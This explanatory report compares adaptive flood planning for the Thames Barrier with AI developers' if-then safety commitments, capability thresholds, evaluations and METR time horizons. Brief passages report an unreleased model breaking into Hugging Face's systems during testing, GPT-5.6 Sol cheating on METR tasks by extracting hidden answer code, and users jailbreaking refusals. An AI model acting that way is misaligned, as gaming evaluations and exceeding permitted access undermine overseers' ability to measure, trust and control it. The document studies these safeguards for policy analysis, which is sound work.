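London has used the pathways approach for longer than almost anywhere else. Its main defence against North Sea surges is the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river that the Environment Agency closes when a dangerous tide is coming. The agency and its partners published the first Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the plan's ten-year review, calls it a frontrunner of the method. The plan covers the defences that protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

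The 2012 planners assumed that the sea would rise by about 90 cm by 2100, but they also checked that their options could cope with an extreme rise of 2.7 metres in the highest water levels. The Environment Agency now says in *Have your say on future of Thames Estuary flood risk* that the sea could rise by more than a metre by 2100.

Higher seas can make the Barrier inadequate long before a wave comes over the top. The Environment Agency has to close the gates more often as the sea rises, and if it closes them too often, it can't maintain them properly and they become less reliable. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that, with higher walls upstream, the agency could let higher tides up the river and close the gates less often. The walls would therefore keep the Barrier adequate for longer, as efficient water use would for the IJsselmeer.

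The Environment Agency finished its first full revision of the plan in 2023, after monitoring had shown that sea-level rise in the estuary was accelerating and that the defences were deteriorating faster than before. According to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the deadline for adapting the defences upstream of the Barrier moved 15 years earlier, to 2050. The deadline for choosing what will replace or upgrade the Barrier moved from 2050 to 2040. All the options for the Barrier, now seven, remain open until then.

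The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, including a replacement for the Barrier by 2070. That is around 50 per cent more than the 2012 estimate, partly because of inflation and partly because the defences are wearing out faster.

The revision is good evidence that monitoring can change a plan. The agency found that conditions had worsened and brought its deadlines forward while there was still time to meet them. The revision is not yet evidence that the plan protects London better than a fixed one would have, because most of the large works are still to come.

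### How early to start

Planners can calculate the latest safe trigger if the signpost changes at a steady rate. Suppose a barrier stops being adequate once the sea has risen by a certain amount, the threshold. While engineers build a replacement, the sea rises further, by the annual rate multiplied by the lead time. The replacement will be ready only if the rise so far, plus this further rise, is no more than the threshold. The latest safe trigger is therefore

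trigger = threshold − rate × lead time

Suppose a barrier fails at 60 cm of sea-level rise and takes 25 years to replace. If the sea rises by 8 mm a year, it will rise by 20 cm during the work, so engineers must start by the time it has risen 40 cm. At 16 mm a year, it will rise by 40 cm during the work, so they must start by 20 cm.

Starting from zero, the sea takes 50 years to reach 40 cm at 8 mm a year, but only 12.5 years to reach 20 cm at 16 mm a year, so doubling the rate cuts the time available for watching and learning to a quarter.

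Planners who assume the wrong rate will start at the wrong time. If they set the trigger at 40 cm and the sea then rises at 16 mm a year, it will reach 60 cm in 12.5 years. The replacement will take 25, so the city will spend 12.5 years without adequate protection. If they set the trigger at 20 cm and the sea rises at only 8 mm a year, they will finish the replacement 25 years before anyone needs it. A cautious planner will usually choose the lower trigger and risk wasting money on an early barrier, because people may die if the barrier is late. That choice is harder to defend if the money would have saved lives elsewhere.

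The rule also assumes that the rate won't change during construction. If the sea is rising at 8 mm a year when work starts at 40 cm, and the rate climbs evenly to 16 mm over the next 25 years, the sea will rise by 30 cm in that time, not 20. It will pass 60 cm after about 18 years, and the safe trigger would have been 30 cm. A quantity that grows exponentially, by a fixed percentage each year, needs a different rule.

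Lead time includes decisions as well as construction. If officials need five years to confirm the reading and another five to approve the money, the lead time in the example grows from 25 to 35 years. The trigger then falls to 32 cm at the slower rate and 4 cm at the faster one. At 16 mm a year, a lead time of 40 years would put the trigger below zero, so planners should have started before the sea began to rise.

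The threshold can also move if the structure wears out sooner than planners expected. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates close so often, according to 72news.ru's *London decides to build a new flood barrier early*. This is a second-hand Russian account, so the details need caution. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) allows 30 years between the decision in 2040 and the new Barrier in 2070. If the work really takes that long, the decision is due in 2030 for a Barrier needed by 2060, and was due in 2020 for one needed by 2050.

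### Seeing the signal in time

A planner may set the right trigger and still notice too late that the signpost has reached it. Haasnoot and colleagues give the example of peak river flows, which water managers would like to use as a sign that climate change is increasing floods. Research by Diermanse and colleagues in 2010 found that this is very difficult, because flows vary so much naturally and the records are short.

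A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose a planner fits a straight line to one measurement a year, and the measurements scatter randomly around the trend. Before the estimated trend is likely to be twice its margin of error (strictly, its standard error), the planner needs roughly

years = (48 × (scatter / yearly trend)²)^(1/3)

where the scatter is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a measurement from the line. If the sea rises by 8 mm a year and the yearly readings scatter by 30 mm, the planner needs about 9 years of data. Now suppose a river's highest flow of the year grows by 0.2 per cent a year but scatters by 20 per cent. The planner needs about 78 years, by which time the flood defences should have been finished long ago. (Both sets of figures are invented.)

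Haasnoot and colleagues therefore recommend signposts that change gradually, such as sea level, population and land use. But these may be only loosely connected to what planners care about. For example, a single extreme tide can flood a city, and average sea level is only a partial guide to that risk.

Averaging several years of readings reduces false alarms but delays true ones. The Thames Barrier had closed more than 220 times by August 2026, and 50 of those closures came in the 2013–14 season. *Before the flood*, from e-mc2.gr, quotes an expert who treats 50 closures a year as the most the Barrier can manage. If the agency had promised to start a replacement after the first year with 50 closures, it would have had to start in 2014 because of one exceptional winter. A five-year average would have avoided that. But when a quantity changes steadily, its five-year average lags by about two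 years, which planners have to add to the lead time.

Planners can reduce the delay by preparing before the signal is clear. They might design the new barrier and buy the land at a lower trigger, then commit the main budget at a higher one. If the first signal proves false, they lose only the money spent on the design. Waiting for certainty makes sense only when the response is quick or the harm is easy to repair.

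### When officials do not act

None of these methods forces anyone to act. By Wack's estimate, most of Shell's critical decision centres did not act on the 1972 scenarios, even though top managers took them seriously. Public officials have additional reasons to delay. An official who starts a flood barrier has to raise the money now, while the people it protects may not be born yet. And because a good trigger comes well before the danger, nothing has gone wrong yet when it is reached.

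Haasnoot and colleagues accept that an adaptive plan has to keep political support, and suggest having designs ready for moments when action is easier. After a dry year, for example, voters are more willing to pay for water storage, and when an old sluice needs repair, engineers can rebuild it for a higher lake. This advice is sensible, but it makes the timing of the work depend partly on luck, since the dry year may come a decade after the trigger.

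Planners can also write a plan into rules that other people must follow. Under the Thames plan, riverside strategies should be part of local planning frameworks by 2030 so that new developments leave room for higher defences, according to the BBC's *Thames flood defences must be raised sooner, says Environment Agency*. Builders and councils would then act on the plan long before anyone has to replace the Barrier.

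An adaptive plan also gives officials a respectable way to delay. They are supposed to change it when the evidence changes, and an outsider may not be able to tell a justified revision from an excuse. The agency set earlier Thames deadlines after monitoring showed conditions had worsened, but a government short of money could postpone them and also call it adaptation. Planners can make unjustified delays harder to disguise by publishing the trigger, the readings and the reasons for any change, and by stating in advance what evidence would justify a later date.

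## What an if-then commitment for AI consists of

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise to stop training a model that reaches a capability threshold, or keep it from customers, until the safeguards are ready. Being able to wait puts the developer in a better position than the Environment Agency, which can't hold back the sea while engineers build a new barrier.

### Where the idea came from

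Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. That month METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, set out the general idea under the same name, with help from Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote two papers on it. The British government put "responsible capability scaling" on the programme of its AI safety summit in November. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. More companies promised to write such policies at a summit in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists policies from Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI, among others.

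In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used the phrase "if-then commitments" in a *Science* paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They wanted the major AI companies to state which safety measures they would take if their systems showed particular dangerous capabilities, as a stopgap until governments finished writing regulations. Karnofsky used the phrase four months later in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, and credited it to another paper.

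### One commitment, part by part

In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky analyzes an example he wrote for the purpose. The threat is that an AI model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of them want to. Karnofsky cites testimony to the US Congress that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from its published genome, though he adds that others might put the number lower. If a model could supply the expertise, anyone with access to it would have an adviser. The danger also depends on things outside the model, such as how easily people can buy synthetic DNA.

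Karnofsky sets the capability threshold at the point where an AI's back-and-forth advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In his notes, he suggests that this person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and that a substantial chance might be anything above 10 per cent.

Developers had published thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them, so Karnofsky (2024) proposed criteria in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. The capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon, with a plausible account of how it leads to great damage. He looked for a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to build, because a developer can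 adopt cheap and quick ones straight away without making them conditional. Of his six candidate capabilities, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the others are mass persuasion and the automation of AI research.

The developer then needs a test. Ideally, researchers would compare how well novices can make and release a real weapon with and without the model's help. Since nobody can do that, researchers can substitute a harmless task with equally difficult steps. A cheaper option is to have a human expert stand in for the model in a chat, see where novices need the most help, and turn those moments into questions for real models. Most tests in 2024 were simpler still and consisted of questions about chemistry and biology. Easy tests are useful only while models fail them, because a model that fails can't give much useful advice, but a model that passes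 may still be a poor adviser.

For later models, Karnofsky suggests "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, the model would have to coach an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If it succeeded, no practical test could show that it lacked the dangerous ability, and the developer should act as though the model might have it.

The required safeguards depend on the threat. Here the developer must stop users from getting the advice and stop terrorists from stealing the weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals. So a developer might add a second AI system to monitor requests, and then hire a red team of testers to try to break the protections, which are good enough only if the red team fails.

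To decide how well to protect model weights, several developers use a RAND scale that matches levels of security to types of attacker. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security only somewhat above the second level for a model that could help with such weapons. The company reasons that the people who would gain most from the model's help, novices, are unlikely to be able to steal it. That is sensible for direct theft, but a more skilled thief could publish the weights, which would make them available to novices too.

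In Karnofsky's example, a developer that can't provide both kinds of protection must not release the model or even store it. In practice the developer would probably have to pause at the first warning signs, because once the weights exist somebody can steal them.

Finally, someone other than the people who built the model has to check the tests and safeguards. The policies of 2024 relied on boards of directors and included plans for outside audits. Karnofsky expected voluntary policies to come first, then industry standards, and then regulation once companies had learned which practices worked. He did not expect voluntary promises alone to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long.

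### How large the buffer should be

Developers test a model only periodically, so the model can pass a threshold between two tests. The buffer, which is the distance between the trigger and the threshold, is meant to prevent this. In its 2023 policy, quoted by Karnofsky, Anthropic measured this distance in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer.

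Suppose a dangerous capability appears at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the test should give a positive result from 100 units. In the worst case, the company tests a model just below 100 units, gets a negative result, and tests again just below 400. The second result is positive, and the capability has not yet appeared. With a threefold buffer, the test would turn positive only at 200 units. A model just below 200 could test negative, and the next test, just below 800, would come after the capability had appeared.

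The trigger for a flood barrier was the threshold minus the rise expected during construction. For a quantity that grows by a constant factor each year, planners have to divide instead:

trigger = threshold ÷ growth during the lead time

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a figure Anthropic uses as an illustration, a developer that needs one year to build its safeguards must start building them when effective compute is at 1/9 of the threshold. If it needs two years, it must start at 1/81. At the same rate, effective compute grows from 400 units to 600 in about two months. That is too short to build strong security, so Anthropic's buffer could work only if the company also kept its promise to stop training.

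The calculation assumes that a capability appears at a predictable amount of effective compute, which nobody can guarantee. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise buffer.

### Compute thresholds, bans, pauses and safety cases

Some rules apply to any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A compute threshold is easy to apply because the developer can estimate the compute before training starts. But it is a rough guide to danger, partly because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. A huge model trained only on weather data may also be unable to answer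 questions about viruses. A developer can combine compute thresholds with capability tests, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it used growth in effective compute to decide when to test a model and the test results to decide what to do.

An if-then commitment allows a company to go ahead with a model once its safeguards meet the required standard, whereas an absolute prohibition applies however good the safeguards are. For example, if a law forbids anyone to build a model that can design new pathogens, a company can't make the model legal by guarding it well.

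An unconditional pause starts on a given date, regardless of what models can do by then. People who think that dangerous models already exist, or that tests can't detect them, have good reason to prefer a pause, because an if-then commitment would take effect too late or never. But everyone bears the full burden of a pause even if the models turn out to be harmless.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases for AI an aspiration and concedes that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case can be the "then" in an if-then commitment. For instance, if a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind requires a safety case before releasing it widely.

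Anthropic has also moved away from listing controls for future models, because it found such lists too rigid. It now asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low, which lets it adopt better protections as they are invented. But outsiders can more easily check whether a listed control exists than whether an argument is strong, and Anthropic accepts that developers may judge such arguments very differently.

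### The argument for if-then commitments

The case for these commitments depends on four claims: that people who disagree about when a capability will arrive can agree on what to do if it does, that safeguards impose little burden before they are needed, that tests can reveal the capability in time, and that developers will keep their promises.

Karnofsky thinks a commitment can appeal both to people who expect the weapons capability soon and to people who doubt it will ever come. The first group expects the commitment to produce strong safeguards quickly, and the second expects it to produce little more than some testing. The newsletter Transformer similarly calls the approach "worldview-agnostic" and describes it as a way out of the evidence dilemma.

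People also disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, and forecasting when capabilities will arrive won't settle that. Karnofsky and Google DeepMind treat persuasion as a possible threshold, while OpenAI removed it from its framework in 2025. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's current policy doesn't. Developers that name the same danger may still set different thresholds for it. For AI research, Google DeepMind's lower threshold is a substantial acceleration of progress, while Anthropic's is a doubling, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. A 50 per cent speed-up might meet Google DeepMind's threshold but not Anthropic's. Anthropic rewrote its definition in April 2026 and again in July, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

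Defenders can reply that the parties can start with some thresholds before they agree on all of them. All three companies have one for chemical or biological weapons. It is also easier to settle what a novice could do with a model's help than to settle when such a model will exist, because biologists can test the novice's abilities in experiments. This is a good reply for the clearest dangers, but it doesn't yet work for the automation of AI research, where the companies are still working out what to look for.

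If-then commitments can require substantial work before a model reaches a threshold, although Transformer argues that until then a company only has to write a plan and test its models regularly. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods, so it changed the interval to six months. The larger problem is that hard safeguards take years to prepare, and by Karnofsky's criteria these are the ones that need a commitment. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to increase hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level.

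Because safeguards take time to build, people who agree on an if-then commitment can still disagree about when to start work, depending on when they expect dangerous models to arrive. Suppose one executive expects a dangerous model in 2028 and another expects one in 2045, and security against theft takes three years to build. Both can sign the same commitment in 2026, but the first wants to start spending at once and the second sees no reason to start before 2042.

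The promise to delay addresses this problem, because a company that prepares late has to wait if the model arrives early. An executive who believes that the model is 19 years away should expect this promise to be almost no burden, so refusing to sign would suggest that he is less confident than he claims. He could fairly object that a test might give a false alarm. The company can also begin with measures that are useful in any case, such as protecting its weights, which are valuable to thieves whether or not the model is dangerous. Preparing safeguards in advance is still expensive, but a commitment is less of a burden than restricting every model from the start.

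Whether tests can reveal a capability in time is an empirical question. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability, and that some people who think the danger is large and close will never find the tests cautious enough. Whether developers keep their promises is also an empirical question, but most of their conduct does little to answer it, because a company whose models have never reached a threshold hasn't yet had to act on its commitment. The informative cases are those in which a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

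### Harms that don't fit

If-then commitments suit dangers that people have to prevent because they could not repair the damage. Karnofsky thinks harms that build up through many small incidents may be better handled by noticing them and responding. He gives the example of a model that is very useful for fraud. After the first cases, banks would spend more on detecting fraud, partly with the same kind of AI, and might contain the problem before the losses became enormous.

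OpenAI now applies similar reasoning. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi could find only one technical reason for the change, a rule limiting the framework to harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable". He worried that such rules would delay action on a danger until it was too late, although he granted that people can sometimes manage a harm after it starts. The rule is reasonable for fraud, since banks notice losses and can often recover the money. It is less convincing for elections, because nobody will rerun the vote and voters may not learn for years that a campaign manipulated them.

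Gradual harms also lack a natural threshold. If people slowly come to rely on AI for judgements they used to make themselves, no single model crosses a threshold, and no single developer can reverse the trend by delaying a release. A government could instead monitor conditions in society, as water managers monitor a river, and promise to act if, for example, reported fraud losses doubled. That would be an ordinary adaptive plan, with the government rather than the developer responsible for acting.

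Threats that nobody listed are even harder to handle. Karnofsky argues that different threats often call for the same safeguards, so strong protection of a model's weights may also help against a danger nobody foresaw. This works best when the danger comes from theft or misuse. It would not have been enough in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People already knew that AI might help with cyberattacks, but this attack came from a model that was still being tested, and safeguards that apply only at release can't prevent an attack during testing.

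A list of thresholds can also include too much. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. A year later the company decided that reaching this threshold didn't call for stronger safeguards, and replaced it with a checkpoint that prompts more testing. Removing a threshold that was set too low is sensible, but outsiders need to see the company's reasons.

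Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the model or enforce safeguards on it. Karnofsky says there is therefore a case for making the "then" a refusal to publish. He does not treat this as settled, since open models help researchers and small companies, and a danger that justifies guarding a private model may not justify giving up those benefits. Google DeepMind allows itself weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks.

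The buffer for a published model should also be larger. If users find a way to make a private model more capable, the developer can test it again and add safeguards. It is too late for that once a model is published, so the test before release has to allow for every improvement others might make later.

### What three developers promise now

The table compares the policies in force at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's dates from July 2026 and Google DeepMind's from April 2026. The OpenAI entries are based on its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and, for its strictest cybersecurity rules, on Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold*.

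| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of thresholds | "Capability or usage thresholds": two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI that might sabotage important work, one for automated research | "High" and "Critical", for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself | "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, with lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for some risks |
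| One definition | Weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, known types of weapon that could be catastrophic | Critical, cybersecurity: without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plans and runs a new attack from a general goal | Cyberattacks: the model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
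| Required safeguards | For the weapons threshold, protections at least as strong as the present ones, including filters, red teams and security controls | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well | A recommended level of security, and a safety case before wide release |
| If safeguards are missing | A promise to delay only for models that cross the AI research threshold, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safeguards | At Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the standard | No wide release until an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable |

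OpenAI's definition is the easiest to test, because testers only need to check whether a model finds working attacks on well-protected systems. To apply Google DeepMind's, someone must also estimate the resulting harm, which depends on how well the victims defend themselves. Google DeepMind may also judge a release less risky if other public models are as capable and less well protected, because it considers marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists.

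OpenAI has made the clearest promise to stop, but the halt lasts only until the company has specified suitable safeguards. It must still have safeguards during development, though how good they must be is less clear. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch complained that the framework sets no level of assurance for them and so "isn't much of a commitment". The Decoder reported that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not rise.

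Anthropic has moved furthest from Karnofsky's model. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. If one of its models crosses a weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or extend its present protections. If those prove inadequate, it says it would strongly consider a pause, but it does not promise to delay. Even if it would consider one, the company still decides at the time, which an if-then commitment was supposed to avoid.

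OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new practices, including a required safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to customers. But the rewritten framework had apparently not appeared by the end of November. OpenAI was still using the old labels that month, when it rated a new model "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

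## Telling whether a model has crossed a threshold

Developers write their thresholds in words. Anthropic's threshold for weapons, for example, depends on whether a model significantly helps people who have basic technical training. Before testers can measure this, they have to decide who these people are, what they have to achieve and how much help counts as significant.

### From a sentence to a test

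A developer that wants to test a model against a threshold like this in biology has several choices to make.

1. It describes a threat model, meaning who might cause the harm and what stops them today. If novices fail because they lack expert advice, the developer should test the model's advice. If they fail because they can't get the materials, good advice changes little.
2. It picks a safe proxy for the dangerous task, such as producing a harmless virus.
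3. It sets a pass mark. Suppose 1 per cent of novices succeed without the model and 3 per cent succeed with it. The model has tripled their success rate, but 97 per cent still fail. It is over the threshold if the pass mark is a doubling of the success rate, and under it if the pass mark is success for one novice in ten.
4. It adds a buffer by acting at a lower result, such as one novice in twenty.

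Two careful developers can use the same definition of a threshold and disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Karnofsky pointed out that phrases in the early policies, such as OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance", left testers a lot of room for interpretation. He thought this was acceptable while models still failed easy tests.

### What an easy test can show

A model that fails an easy test is unlikely to be dangerous, but one that passes may still be a poor adviser. The difference shows up in the probabilities. If *p* is the probability, before the test, that a model is dangerous, *a* is the share of dangerous models that pass and *b* is the share of harmless models that pass, then

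probability after a pass = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

The table uses invented figures and starts from a 10 per cent probability that the model is dangerous.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 99% | 80% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Hard laboratory trial | 70% | 2% | 80% | 3% |

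A model that fails the quiz is almost certainly not dangerous, but a pass hardly changes the probability that a model is dangerous, because most harmless models pass too. The quiz also becomes less useful as models improve. Once 99 per cent of harmless models pass, that probability stays at 10 per cent whether a model passes or fails.

Anthropic (2026) announced in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to argue strongly that it was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and admitted that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

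### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work needed to make a virus. At publication it was the largest trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

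The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Researchers use this type of virus to carry genes, and it is not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

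Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or raising it to more than two and a half times as much.

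The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

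Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance.

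It isn't clear whether these models exceeded Karnofsky's suggested threshold, a 10 per cent chance that a novice succeeds. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 13 per cent. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in that participants had an equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project, but harder in that an attacker might have more than eight weeks and could ask other people for help.

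The participants may not have got the best out of the models. They had only four hours of training in using AI, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, people who used AI more were no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case.

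A larger trial would still be slow. This one began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before it ended. By the time the results came out in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers could analyse their data faster, but the cells would still need time to grow. A developer about to release a model must choose between a quick, largely inconclusive test and a slow one whose results will describe an older model.

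### METR's time horizon

Tests of software skills are faster because a computer can mark the answers. METR uses them to estimate a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures difficulty. The model is usually several times faster than the expert.

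METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the time horizon and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *k* is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance only on tasks a quarter as long. An employer who needs reliable work should look at the shorter figure, but the longer one may be a better guide to the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

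METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon had risen from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's previous task set gave 109 days, rather than 89, for the period since 2024.

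When models' time horizons were short, METR could use them to help rule out danger. In 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. Later models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that to find the upper limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model can't do, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones.

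The long tasks are also the least well measured. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Details of the analysis also affect recent models more. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that lowered their time horizons by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older models. Since May, METR has warned that any time horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

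Cheating made it even harder to measure a model's capabilities in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
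|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

There is a case for each treatment. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, and breaking into hidden code is itself a worrying skill. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other models, and so did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. That conclusion may be right, but it rests partly on the assumption that Sol followed the trend, which is something a test should check.

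METR has since added much longer tasks and some that need more judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives second-hand figures from The Information, which put GPT-6 Astra's limit at tasks of about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. Models did worse when METR asked them to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

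Critics think the horizon exaggerates what AI can do. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in real work. He adds that the length of these tasks grew far more slowly at OpenAI from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

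METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most real work. This is a serious objection to using them to forecast job losses. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and software can similarly check whether an attempt at a METR task has succeeded.

### When to start if ability grows exponentially

To set a trigger on the time horizon, a developer again divides the threshold by the growth it expects during the lead time. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it doubles *L* / *D* times during a lead time of *L* months. For the safeguards to be ready exactly when the horizon reaches the threshold,

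trigger × 2^(*L* / *D*) = threshold

and therefore

trigger = threshold ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If the threshold is a horizon of 16 hours, task length is only a proxy for danger. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 16 hours, and a long horizon on software tasks doesn't prove that a model could help someone make a weapon.

| Doubling time | Trigger with a lead time of 12 months | Trigger with a lead time of 24 months |
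|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 4 months | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| 89 days | 0.9 hours | 3 minutes |

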